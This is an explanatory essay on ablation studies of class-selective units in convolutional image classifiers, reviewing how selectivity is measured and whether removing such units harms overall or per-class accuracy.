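# Ablating class-selective units in vision networks, and what the results imply for removing capabilities from language models

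## What is a class-selective unit, and what does ablating one test?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes on the output of the layer before. The layers consist of units, and some units in a trained network respond mostly to pictures of a single class. Researchers call these units class-selective. They ablate a unit by switching it off in the trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. From 2018 onward several groups ablated class-selective units to find out whether networks depend on them, and their answers seemed to conflict. The dispute also matters for language models, because one proposal for making them safer is to find and remove the parts behind an unwanted capability.

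### From picture to class scores

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer contains filters, which are small blocks of adjustable numbers called weights. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the paper that opened the dispute, studied among other networks an eleven-layer classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Its filters all cover a patch of 3 by 3 positions, so each filter in the first layer has 27 weights, nine per colour. The network multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and repeats this at successive positions across the picture. The results form a new grid called the filter's feature map. A final step, the rectifier or ReLU, replaces every negative number in the map with zero.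 The resulting numbers are the filter's activations, which are high where the picture matches the pattern in the weights and zero where it does not.

Each second-layer filter takes in all the feature maps of the first layer. The ten-class network has 64 of these maps, so a second-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and can respond to combinations of the simpler patterns. In deeper layers, the maps usually become coarser and more numerous. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes for AlexNet, a much-studied design from 2012, which has 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers in the first layer and 256 maps of 13 by 13 in the fifth. AlexNet then has two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 neurons each. Each of these neurons takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer and outputs one number instead of a map. The last layer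 has one neuron per class, and its outputs are the class scores. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, without assigning a role to any particular filter. Only the neurons in the last layer have to correspond to classes. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" to mean a whole feature map in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a fully connected layer.

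### Why selective units attracted attention

Neuroscientists have long studied brains one cell at a time, recording from a neuron while presenting stimuli and noting which ones make it fire. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, call this the canonical first approach to the nervous system and credit it with several Nobel Prizes. This approach also produced the idea of the "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires for one person or one kind of object and little else.

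Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) started from that idea in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. (The network was not strictly convolutional, since its weights differed from one image position to the next.) They then tested each unit as a face detector by choosing a threshold and counting every picture that activated the unit above it as a face. The best unit was right on 81.7% of 37,000 test pictures. Another, the "cat" unit, reached 74.8% on cat faces. About a third of the test pictures showed faces, so always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time, and the cat test kept the same proportions. The cat unit did respond selectively to cat faces, but it beat a constant answer by only ten percentage points, which is far from what a grandmother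 neuron would achieve.

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained a supervised classifier with the AlexNet design on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named the scene but never the objects in it. For each unit, they collected the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, isolated the regions responsible, and asked paid online workers to name the common theme and mark the pictures that did not fit. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the pictures fit the theme, and in the later layers many of the themes were objects. In a separate test, the team erased as much of each picture as they could without changing the network's answer. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, which suggests that the network recognises bedrooms largely by their beds, though the test does not link that ability to any one unit.

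The best-known case in text is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit turned out to track whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When they fixed the unit's value while the network generated text, the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, depending on the value.

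Only that last experiment shows that the unit can influence the output. It doesn't show that the unit is necessary, because the network may have other routes to the same behaviour. Later ablations of the sentiment neuron gave inconclusive results. Morcos and colleagues observed that none of this earlier work had tested whether a unit's selectivity is related to how much the network depends on it.

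### Putting a number on selectivity

Such a test requires a score for every unit, and Morcos and colleagues adapted one from neuroscience. For a convolutional unit, average the feature map so that each picture yields a single number, then average those numbers over all the test pictures of each class. The class selectivity index compares the highest class mean with the mean over all the other classes:

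index = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) ÷ (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

The rectifier leaves no negative activations, so the index ranges from 0, for a unit whose average activation is the same for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. A unit with an average activation of 8 for goldfinches and 2 across the other classes scores (8 − 2) ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.6.

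The index measures preference for a single class, so a very informative unit can score low. Suppose a unit in a ten-class network outputs 8 for every picture of five classes and 0 for every picture of the other five. Its highest class mean is 8. Of the other nine classes, four have a mean of 8 and five have a mean of 0, so their average is about 3.56. The index is then (8 − 3.56) ÷ (8 + 3.56), or about 0.38, even though the unit perfectly separates one half of the classes from the other.

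Mutual information, which Morcos and colleagues used to check their results, ranks such units differently. It measures, in bits, how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. If the ten classes are equally common, the half-and-half unit supplies one bit. A unit that is active for every picture of one class and silent for everything else has a perfect index of 1 but supplies only about 0.47 bits, because it is silent nine times out of ten, and its silence rules out just one class. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of units in the ten-class networks but raised their mutual information.

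A third measure, concept alignment, uses outlined objects, parts and materials instead of classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses it alongside the selectivity index. In pictures where people have outlined these concepts, one marks the area where the unit is strongly active, then divides its overlap with the outlined area by the total area the two cover. The unit's score is its highest ratio across 1,198 concepts. A unit aligned with wheels may respond to buses, tow trucks and bicycles, and so have only a middling selectivity index for any of them.

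Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) report in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* that the choice of measure matters a good deal. They ran AlexNet on its training domain, everyday objects in 1,000 classes, and scored the same units in several ways. One unit in fc6 looked like a Monarch butterfly detector by its precision score, which covers only the strongest activations, because 95 of the 100 pictures that activated it most showed that species. But the network had correctly recognised many more Monarch pictures than these, and across the full set the unit's most common activation was zero. Fewer than 5% of the Monarch pictures activated the unit more strongly than all the pictures of other classes did.

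Gale and colleagues found faults in the selectivity index too. A unit that responds only to one picture of a class gets the maximum score of 1, even though it misses every other member of the class. A unit can also separate one class from all others without error and score only 0.06, if its activation is high for everything and slightly higher for that class (0.9 against 0.8, say). These examples are constructed, but the index can also mislead for real units. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, the class with the second-highest mean activation. When there are 1,000 classes and a unit rarely responds, its mean activation over "the other classes" is close to zero whichever class is left out, so a high index may reflect how rarely the unit responds more than how exclusively it responds to one class. A fuller version of the comparison, *Are there any 'object detectors'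 in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), added hit rates and false-alarm rates, and reported that the most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates, or both.

This matters for the ablation dispute because Morcos and colleagues had found that the index poorly predicts how important a unit is to overall performance. Gale and colleagues suggested that the index's flaws might help explain this finding, but they did not test the idea by ablating units. More recent work makes their suggestion plausible but does not confirm it. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four measures of face selectivity in a network trained on both faces and objects. One measure flagged up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, while the other three flagged at most 3%. Lado and Dobs also ranked whole feature maps by how much damage removing them caused, and even the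 measure that best matched this ranking had an absolute correlation with it of only 0.29. A simple classifier could still read a face's identity about equally well from the feature maps that each measure picked out, so the measures roughly agree on where the information is even though they disagree on which units matter most.

### Switching a unit off

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that does not depend on the input image. The rest of the network runs as before, and the experimenter compares accuracy with and without the unit.

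The most common way to ablate a unit is to hold its activation at zero for every image. Another is to hold it at its average over a set of images, which is meant to disturb later layers less than zero would. A third is to change the weights, as Zhou and colleagues did in their 2018 ablation study by setting a unit's weights and bias to zero. In a plain network this has the same effect as holding the activation at zero, because the unit's weighted sum is then zero and the rectifier leaves zero unchanged. If batch normalization comes between the sum and the rectifier, it can add a constant, so the two methods may differ. Engineers also delete weights when they prune a network to make it smaller, whereas Morcos and colleagues stressed that they changed only activations, not weights.

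Morcos and colleagues compared replacing feature maps with their mean and replacing them with zero, removing more and more maps from their ten-class convolutional networks by each method. Holding maps at their mean did significantly more damage than holding them at zero, and they used zero from then on. They noted that a value far from a unit's usual range would be likely to harm performance drastically, which suggests a possible explanation. For a selective unit behind a rectifier, zero is often the most common value, as it was for the Monarch unit. Such a unit may hardly ever take its mean value, and holding it there feeds the later layers a faint, constant signal for one class, whatever the picture shows. The result comes from one family of networks, and the comparison could well turn out differently in a network whose units are seldom at zero.

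Experimenters also have to decide how many units to remove. In single ablation, they switch off one unit, record the loss, and restore the unit before testing the next, which gives one number per unit. In cumulative ablation, they leave each unit off as they remove more, which gives a curve from the network's full accuracy down to chance level. The order of removal matters in cumulative ablation. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order and averaged over ten orderings because they wanted to know how fragile the network was in general. Zhou and colleagues in 2018 instead chose at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class.

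Single and cumulative ablation can give different results for the same unit. If two units carry the same information about goldfinches, removing either one has little effect because the other remains, so both appear unimportant under single ablation. Removing both may make the network fail on goldfinches altogether. Leavitt and Morcos warn that, because of this redundancy, a small drop in performance after a single ablation does not prove that the property under study is unimportant. Cumulative ablation can expose redundancy, but each removal also takes the network further from the conditions in which it was trained, so some of the drop may come from general disruption.

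Accuracy over all pictures can hide a severe loss in one class. In a network that classifies 365 kinds of scene, with equally many test pictures of each, failing on every picture of one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded both the overall accuracy drop and the class accuracy drop, which is the drop in accuracy on pictures of one class.

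Once these choices are made, an ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a unit for a given task and set of pictures, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. The other weights were trained with the unit present, and Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing it tests only how the network performs after damage that training did not prepare it for. A network could depend heavily on its cat unit and still have learned to recognise cats just as well without one if it had been trained differently. Meta AI (2020) argued that if researchers can train networks that have no cat neurons and still recognise cats equally well, then cat neurons are the wrong place to look for an explanation of how networks work. Ablation cannot test whether such networks can be trained, because it is done after training has ended.

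## Does removing highly selective units hurt overall performance most?

In most of the image classifiers that researchers have tested, ablating a unit that responds mainly to one class harms overall performance no more than ablating a less selective unit, and in some layers it does less harm. Morcos and colleagues reached this result at the end of a longer inquiry into why some networks generalise, meaning that they classify unfamiliar pictures nearly as well as their training pictures, while others of the same size do not. That inquiry led them to suspect that selective units might be a handicap.

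### Networks that memorise rely more on single directions

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. The smallest has two fully connected hidden layers and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second is the eleven-layer convolutional network, which sorts small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The third is a 50-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry the input of a group of layers around the group. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and is scored by top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

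A large network can memorise its training set, even when the labels are random. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that ablation should detect this. A network that has learned a general rule for telling cats from trucks needs to store only the rule, while one that memorises has to store something for each picture. Memorising therefore takes up more of the network's capacity and more of its single directions, where a single direction is the activation of one unit or of one fixed linear combination of units. Disturbing a random direction should then be more likely to affect something the network needs if the network has memorised.

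To test this, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels. Each class kept the same number of pictures, but the network could only memorise the shuffled labels. After training, they ablated more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training pictures, because a network cannot generalise from random labels. They removed units from every layer of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the two larger networks. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always make a network more fragile.

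Ablating units only tests directions in activation space that align with individual units. Morcos and colleagues therefore also added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, which pushes the network along arbitrary combinations of units. As with ablation, the memorising networks degraded faster in both the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments.

The difference might have depended on the shuffled labels, which are an artificial handicap, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 copies of the CIFAR-10 network on the true labels. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, the order in which they received the pictures, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks that collapsed faster under ablation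 (measured by a smaller area under the ablation curve) tended to have a larger generalisation error. The networks fell into clusters, which Morcos and colleagues said might be because training tends to find only a few kinds of solution. The learning rate could also have affected both generalisation and fragility, so the correlation does not establish that reliance on single directions causes poor generalisation.

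The area under a network's ablation curve was a good predictor of how well the network generalised, though. As a digit network trained, this area began to shrink when the losses on training and test pictures started to diverge, which is the usual sign of memorising. Morcos and colleagues also trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under the curve and accuracy on test pictures. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and chose the one that best withstood ablation. It was the most accurate combination in only 13% of draws, but it was among the top five in 83%.

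### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout, a training technique that closely resembles ablation, switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step so that the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues argued that it can reduce a network's reliance on single directions, but only up to a point. A memorising network can withstand dropout by copying the information in one direction to several others, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout fraction makes necessary. With a fraction of 0.2, a network has to work without a fifth of its units, and training does not encourage it to withstand the loss of half.

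Digit networks trained with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kept nearly all their training accuracy until the fraction of ablated units exceeded the dropout fraction, whether they were trained on true or random labels. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout fractions, which suggests that their robustness did not come mainly from dropout.

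Batch normalization had a clearer effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to random ablation than networks trained without it. Batch normalization also lowers selectivity, so the more robust networks had fewer highly selective units. This led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether such units help a network. The correlation alone is not enough to tell, because batch normalization changes many things about training and may increase robustness and lower selectivity through separate mechanisms.

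### Selectivity and the damage done by ablation

Morcos and colleagues had so far removed units in random order. To test selectivity, they took networks trained on true labels, ablated one unit at a time, and compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity index. They measured damage as the rise in test loss. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for each picture it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.22, but the answer stays correct. Loss can therefore show the small effect of removing a single unit when accuracy may not change.

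Spearman's correlation measures how closely the ranking of units by class selectivity matches their ranking by how much damage ablating them causes. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the digit network the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective maps had no more impact than ablating non-selective ones.

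Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This share is under 1% for the digit network and about 18% for CIFAR-10, so even in CIFAR-10, selectivity doesn't account for most of the variation in the maps' importance.

Gale and colleagues suspected that flaws in the index might explain this result. Morcos and colleagues ran two checks that bear on that suspicion. They repeated the tests with mutual information, which was also generally a poor predictor of damage, apart from some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Flaws in the index are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which engineers use to decide which filters they can safely prune. That sum was already known to predict the effect of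 removing a filter fairly well. It had no correlation with selectivity in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. It is therefore possible to predict which units matter more, but not from their class selectivity.

### One correlation for all layers, or one for each

The correlation of −0.428 is hard to interpret because it pools feature maps from all layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and both selectivity and ablation damage vary with depth. Selectivity rises from the early layers to the late ones, while the damage from ablation falls. Damage may fall partly because the layers get wider. The first layer has 64 maps and the last has 512, so one early map is a much larger share of its layer's output. Pooling layers with these opposite trends produces a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage are unrelated within each layer.

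A constructed example with eight units makes the effect visible.

| Layer | Selectivity of its four units | Rise in loss when each is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 |

Spearman's correlation is exactly 0 within each layer but −0.76 across all eight units, entirely because of the difference between the layers. In the same way, pooling units from different layers could hide a positive relationship within layers.

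Because depth might matter, Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer. Early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and importance. Pooling the layers is therefore not the only source of the −0.428, since more selective maps did tend to matter less within the early layers. But how much of it comes from differences between layers cannot be determined from that coefficient alone. Selectivity indices are also low in early layers, so even the top-ranked map there may have only a mild preference for one class. One would expect to find something like a cat neuron in the late layers, where selective units were neither more nor less important than others, a weaker result than −0.428 suggests.

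Depth also mattered in a later ablation of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that removing units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, did less damage than random removal in the early and middle layers but more in the last group of layers.

### Deleting units from AlexNet and VGG-19

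Stronger evidence for a negative relationship comes from a study that analysed each layer separately. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted single units from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. They used both a selectivity index and sparseness, which approaches 1 when a unit responds to a single picture and 0 when it responds equally to all of them.

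| Layer | Correlation of damage with selectivity index | Correlation of damage with sparseness | Median change in loss from deleting one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 | +0.053% |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.064% |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 | +0.023% |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 | +0.030% |

Each row covers units from a single layer, so differences in depth cannot have produced these correlations. They are clearly negative in fc6 and close to zero in fc7. Most of the convolutional layers also showed a negative relationship. These results differ somewhat from the earlier study, in which the relationship vanished in the later layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy.

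Deleting a single unit barely changed the loss. Deleting one highly selective unit in AlexNet's fc6, with an index of 0.96, lowered the loss by 0.051%, a slight improvement. Deleting a less selective one, with an index of 0.71, raised it by 0.293%. Even this second, "non-selective" unit had an average response to the class it responded to most that was almost six times its average response to the rest. The median index in the layer was 0.90, and Kanda and colleagues concede that "relatively non-selective" would be a better name. They were mostly comparing extremely selective units with strongly selective ones. They also tested on unusually easy pictures, keeping only the five best-recognised out of 50 for each class, so the relative effects of deleting more and less selective units might differ on harder pictures.

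Kanda and colleagues looked at 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that had a selectivity index above the median and whose deletion lowered the loss. Deleting one of these units typically made performance slightly worse on the class it responded to most and slightly better on the other classes. The improvement on the other classes is almost guaranteed, because the units were chosen for lowering the overall loss when deleted, and the other 999 classes make up almost the whole test set. The decline on the preferred class is more informative, since nothing in the selection required it. It means that a unit can be of some use to its own class while slightly harming the network's overall performance.

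Deletion lowered the loss for 597 of the about 2,048 units in that layer with an index above the median, or fewer than a third. The count for VGG-19 was similar, at 621. The slight improvement that the paper's summary reports from deleting a selective unit therefore applies to only a minority of the more selective units. Deleting most of them had little or no effect, or did slight harm.

Kanda and colleagues tested whether selective units are useless, in which case a network of only less selective units should perform best. They deleted many units at once and varied the mix of units above and below the median selectivity, with the number of units fixed at 1,000. They measured top-5 accuracy instead of loss, because mass deletion raised the loss by more than 1,000%. Networks with both kinds of unit performed best, and those with only one kind did worse, whichever kind it was. So a network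 can apparently do without one selective unit while some two thousand others like it remain, but it does worse without all of them.

### Units selective for orientation

Many units are selective for edges at a particular angle, and for these the evidence points the other way. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that ablating units with high orientation selectivity harmed classification accuracy more than ablating those with low selectivity. He also found that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalise better.

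Leavitt and Morcos point out that orientation selectivity is far less abstract than class selectivity, because it concerns a specific property of the image and not a meaningful category. This difference largely reconciles the two sets of results. Vertical edges occur in buses, doors, bottles and tree trunks, so a unit that responds only to vertical edges can have high orientation selectivity and a low class selectivity index, and losing it may affect many classes. A unit that responds only to goldfinches is useful for just one class. Both findings could therefore hold in the same network, and even for the same unit. Ukita's result does rule out the broader claim that selectivity in general does not matter. Morcos and colleagues had not made that claim. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not apply to it.

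### From "poor predictor" to "harmful"

In their discussion, Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly class-selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance". They added that further work would have to settle the matter, but the suggestion drew more attention than the caveat. Martin's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, lists "harmful" and "unimportant" among the conflicting conclusions researchers have reached about highly selective units. In a summary for general readers, DeepMind (2018), the company where Morcos and colleagues did the work, made only the more modest claim that "cat neurons" and other easily interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones.

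The ablations support the modest claim that selective units tend to matter less, since selectivity correlates negatively with the damage done by removing a unit. This does not show that the network would be better off without them. The correlation could be −0.428 even if every ablation raised the loss, as long as removing selective units raised it least. A unit is harmful in a trained network only if removing it lowers the loss. The clearest cases are the fc6 units in AlexNet and VGG-19, where the gain was a small fraction of one per cent. The other evidence that selectivity is harmful is that batch normalization lowers it and makes networks more robust, but this is a correlation between two effects of one technique.

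Even the modest version matters for people who study networks by looking for selective units, an approach that Morcos and colleagues warned may mislead. The warning extends to linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what can be read from them. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that these probes pick out highly selective units as the most important ones, and that checking whether the network actually relies on those units requires an ablation. The result of that check still depends on the performance measure. Nearly all the figures in these studies average over every class, and Zhou and colleagues objected that a unit selective for beds can be almost irrelevant to such an average even when the network relies heavily on it to recognize bedrooms.

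## Does the damage fall on particular classes?

Zhou and colleagues tested their objection to overall accuracy on AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network, which they trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Their leading example is a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to beds. When they ablated it, the Places-trained AlexNet's overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

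The two results are consistent because each of the 365 classes counts equally towards overall accuracy, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by 23 ÷ 365, or about 0.06 of a point. The 15 points lost on bedrooms lower it by another 0.04, so these two classes account for about half of the overall drop. In a ten-class task, a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which an experimenter would probably notice.

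Averaging over classes also affects which units look important. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on each of the 365 classes by 0.2 of a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 of a point without B but only 0.06 without A, so B ranks well above A. If selective units tend to resemble A and unselective ones B, selectivity will correlate negatively with overall damage, even though selective units matter a great deal to their own classes. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues.

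Averaging over classes could explain the results for the ImageNet network, where each class makes up only a thousandth of the average. It explains the CIFAR-10 results less well. With only ten classes, averaging hides much less of the damage to any one class, yet this network showed the most negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason the selective maps in that network mattered less.

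### Selectivity and the worst-hit class

For each unit they ablated, Zhou and colleagues recorded the accuracy drop in the class that lost the most. This drop exceeded 10 points for more than half of the units in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet, although no single ablation there lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, ablating a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

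Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more selective a unit is, the less its ablation tends to reduce overall accuracy and the more it tends to reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class. They report a positive correlation between selectivity and the overall accuracy drop, and a negative one between selectivity and the largest class accuracy drop. Taken literally, these signs would mean the opposite, but they fit the conclusion if a drop counts as a negative change in accuracy. Concept alignment followed the same pattern, but was more weakly correlated with damage to the worst-hit class, probably because several classes can share a concept. The sum of a filter's absolute weights, by contrast, was useful for predicting both kinds of damage.

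Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they could use a unit's selectivity to predict which class its removal would harm most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the fifth-layer units of three copies. It took a unit's selectivity for each class and predicted which class's accuracy would drop most. On the units of the other two copies, it was right 38.08% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

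Concept alignment reached 38.67%, and a combination of three measures reached 39.06%. The two test networks had 512 fifth-layer units in total (256 each), so these scores correspond to 195, 198 and 200 correct predictions. The differences are too small to show that any one measure is better. All of them named the wrong class for about six in ten units, so selectivity is a useful clue to a unit's role but a poor substitute for ablating it.

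### How much of the largest drop is noise?

The largest class accuracy drop is biased upward. Each class has a limited number of test pictures, so an ablation will lower the measured accuracy of some classes and raise that of others by chance. Taking the largest of 365 drops selects a class whose drop was inflated by chance, so even a unit that matters equally to every class will appear to matter more to one of them.

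For a rough estimate of this bias, suppose an ablation changes the network's answer from right to wrong on an average of 2% of each class's pictures, and from wrong to right on another 2%, so the true drop is zero in every class. With n pictures per class, the measured drop in one class has a standard deviation of about √(0.04 ÷ n). The largest of 365 independent drops is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above.

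The number of pictures matters, and the sources give different figures for Places. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test pictures per class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report 100 in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later study that shares several authors with the first.

| Test set | Classes | Pictures per class | Standard deviation in one class | Typical largest drop from chance alone |
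|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, larger count | 365 | 200 | 1.4 points | about 4 points |
| Places, smaller count | 365 | 100 | 2.0 points | about 6 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 2.8 points | about 9 points |

The 4% is an assumption, and if the true share were four times as large, the last two columns would double. Even then, chance would not produce a drop of 23 or 50 points. Chance is also unlikely to explain why removing a bed unit hurt the youth hostel and bedroom classes most. More than half of the units had a largest drop above 10 points, but this finding is less secure because chance could account for a good part of a 10-point drop.

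Zhou and colleagues ran a control experiment that bears on this problem, although they designed it to test whether units differ from arbitrary directions in activation space. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, making each new coordinate a random mixture of all the units. They then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel and the network's answers stay the same. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller after removing a random direction than after removing a unit, both in AlexNet's fifth layer and in the last group of layers in the residual network.

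The largest drop for a random direction is also the largest of many noisy numbers, measured on the same classes and pictures. If ablating units and ablating random directions changed about equally many answers, both largest drops would be biased upward by about the same amount, and the gap between them would reflect real specialisation. But ablating units caused slightly more overall damage, so it may have changed more answers, which would make the class accuracies noisier and the largest drops larger. The random-direction control makes it hard to dismiss the whole pattern as noise, but it doesn't show how much of any single unit's largest drop is real.

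The prediction experiment is evidence that chance is not the whole explanation, because chance alone would not make a unit's worst-hit class predictable from units in other networks. Some of the 38% may come from classes that are fragile whichever unit one removes, since the regression could learn which classes these are. The most direct way to control for chance would be to find the worst-hit class using half of the pictures and measure its loss on the other half.

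### Training can spread the damage

Training also affects how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, but ablating individual units caused smaller accuracy drops in the classes they affected most. This fits the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization lowers selectivity.

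Dropout had a stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy with a dropout fraction of 0.5 on the fifth-layer maps, which lowered accuracy by 2%. The largest drops in class accuracy from ablating units in that layer became much smaller, and far fewer of the units matched a recognisable concept. In the fourth layer, however, the largest drops grew, which ablating only fifth-layer units would not have revealed. Dropout seems to have spread the information about a class across the fifth layer while making the network depend more on particular units in the fourth.

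### Some classes improve

Ablating a unit can also raise accuracy on some classes. Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains in a few classes that had no evident connection to the ablated unit. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, observed gains in two very different networks. The first was a small classifier of handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and 94.6% test accuracy. They ablated every unit in its first hidden layer in turn, without choosing units for their selectivity or effect.

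With so few units and classes, the damage was easy to see in average accuracy. Ablating one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each. Another unit mattered mainly for the digit 1, and removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test set, so failing on every image of one digit would lower overall accuracy by about ten points. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The test set has about a thousand images of each digit, so a gain of that size is unlikely to be chance.

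Meyes and colleagues suggest that training trades a few errors on one digit for many correct answers on others. This is plausible because a classifier gives only one answer per picture, so its classes compete. If a unit supports the answer "3", removing it may let the network label an ambiguous 5 correctly.

Their second network was VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. They removed groups of filters with similar weights, each group containing 1% to 25% of a layer's filters. Again, they did not use class selectivity or measured damage to choose the filters. Most classes lost accuracy, but some gained, especially when the groups were small and the layer mattered little to overall performance. These gains are harder to interpret than those in the digit network. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the measured changes are noisy, and noise tends to exaggerate the largest gain among 1,000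 classes just as it exaggerates the largest loss.

Meyes and colleagues then retrained damaged copies of VGG-19. After they removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most important layers, a single pass through the training set restored top-5 accuracy to within one point of its original value. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original. This supports the warning by Leavitt and Morcos that ablation tests a network on damage it was not trained to withstand.

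### Removing the units that matter most to one class

Removing one unit rarely destroys a network's ability to recognize a class, so several groups removed the units that a class depends on most. Zhou and colleagues removed units cumulatively from the fifth layer, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class. The class lost about 28% of its accuracy on average after five units were removed, and more than 40% after ten. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

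This greedy search chose units by the measured effect of removing them, so it cannot show that selective units are the important ones. It also has a selection bias, because Zhou and colleagues used the same validation pictures to choose the units and to score the result. The search was more likely to pick units whose removal looked harmful by chance, whereas the random sets were chosen without regard to accuracy.

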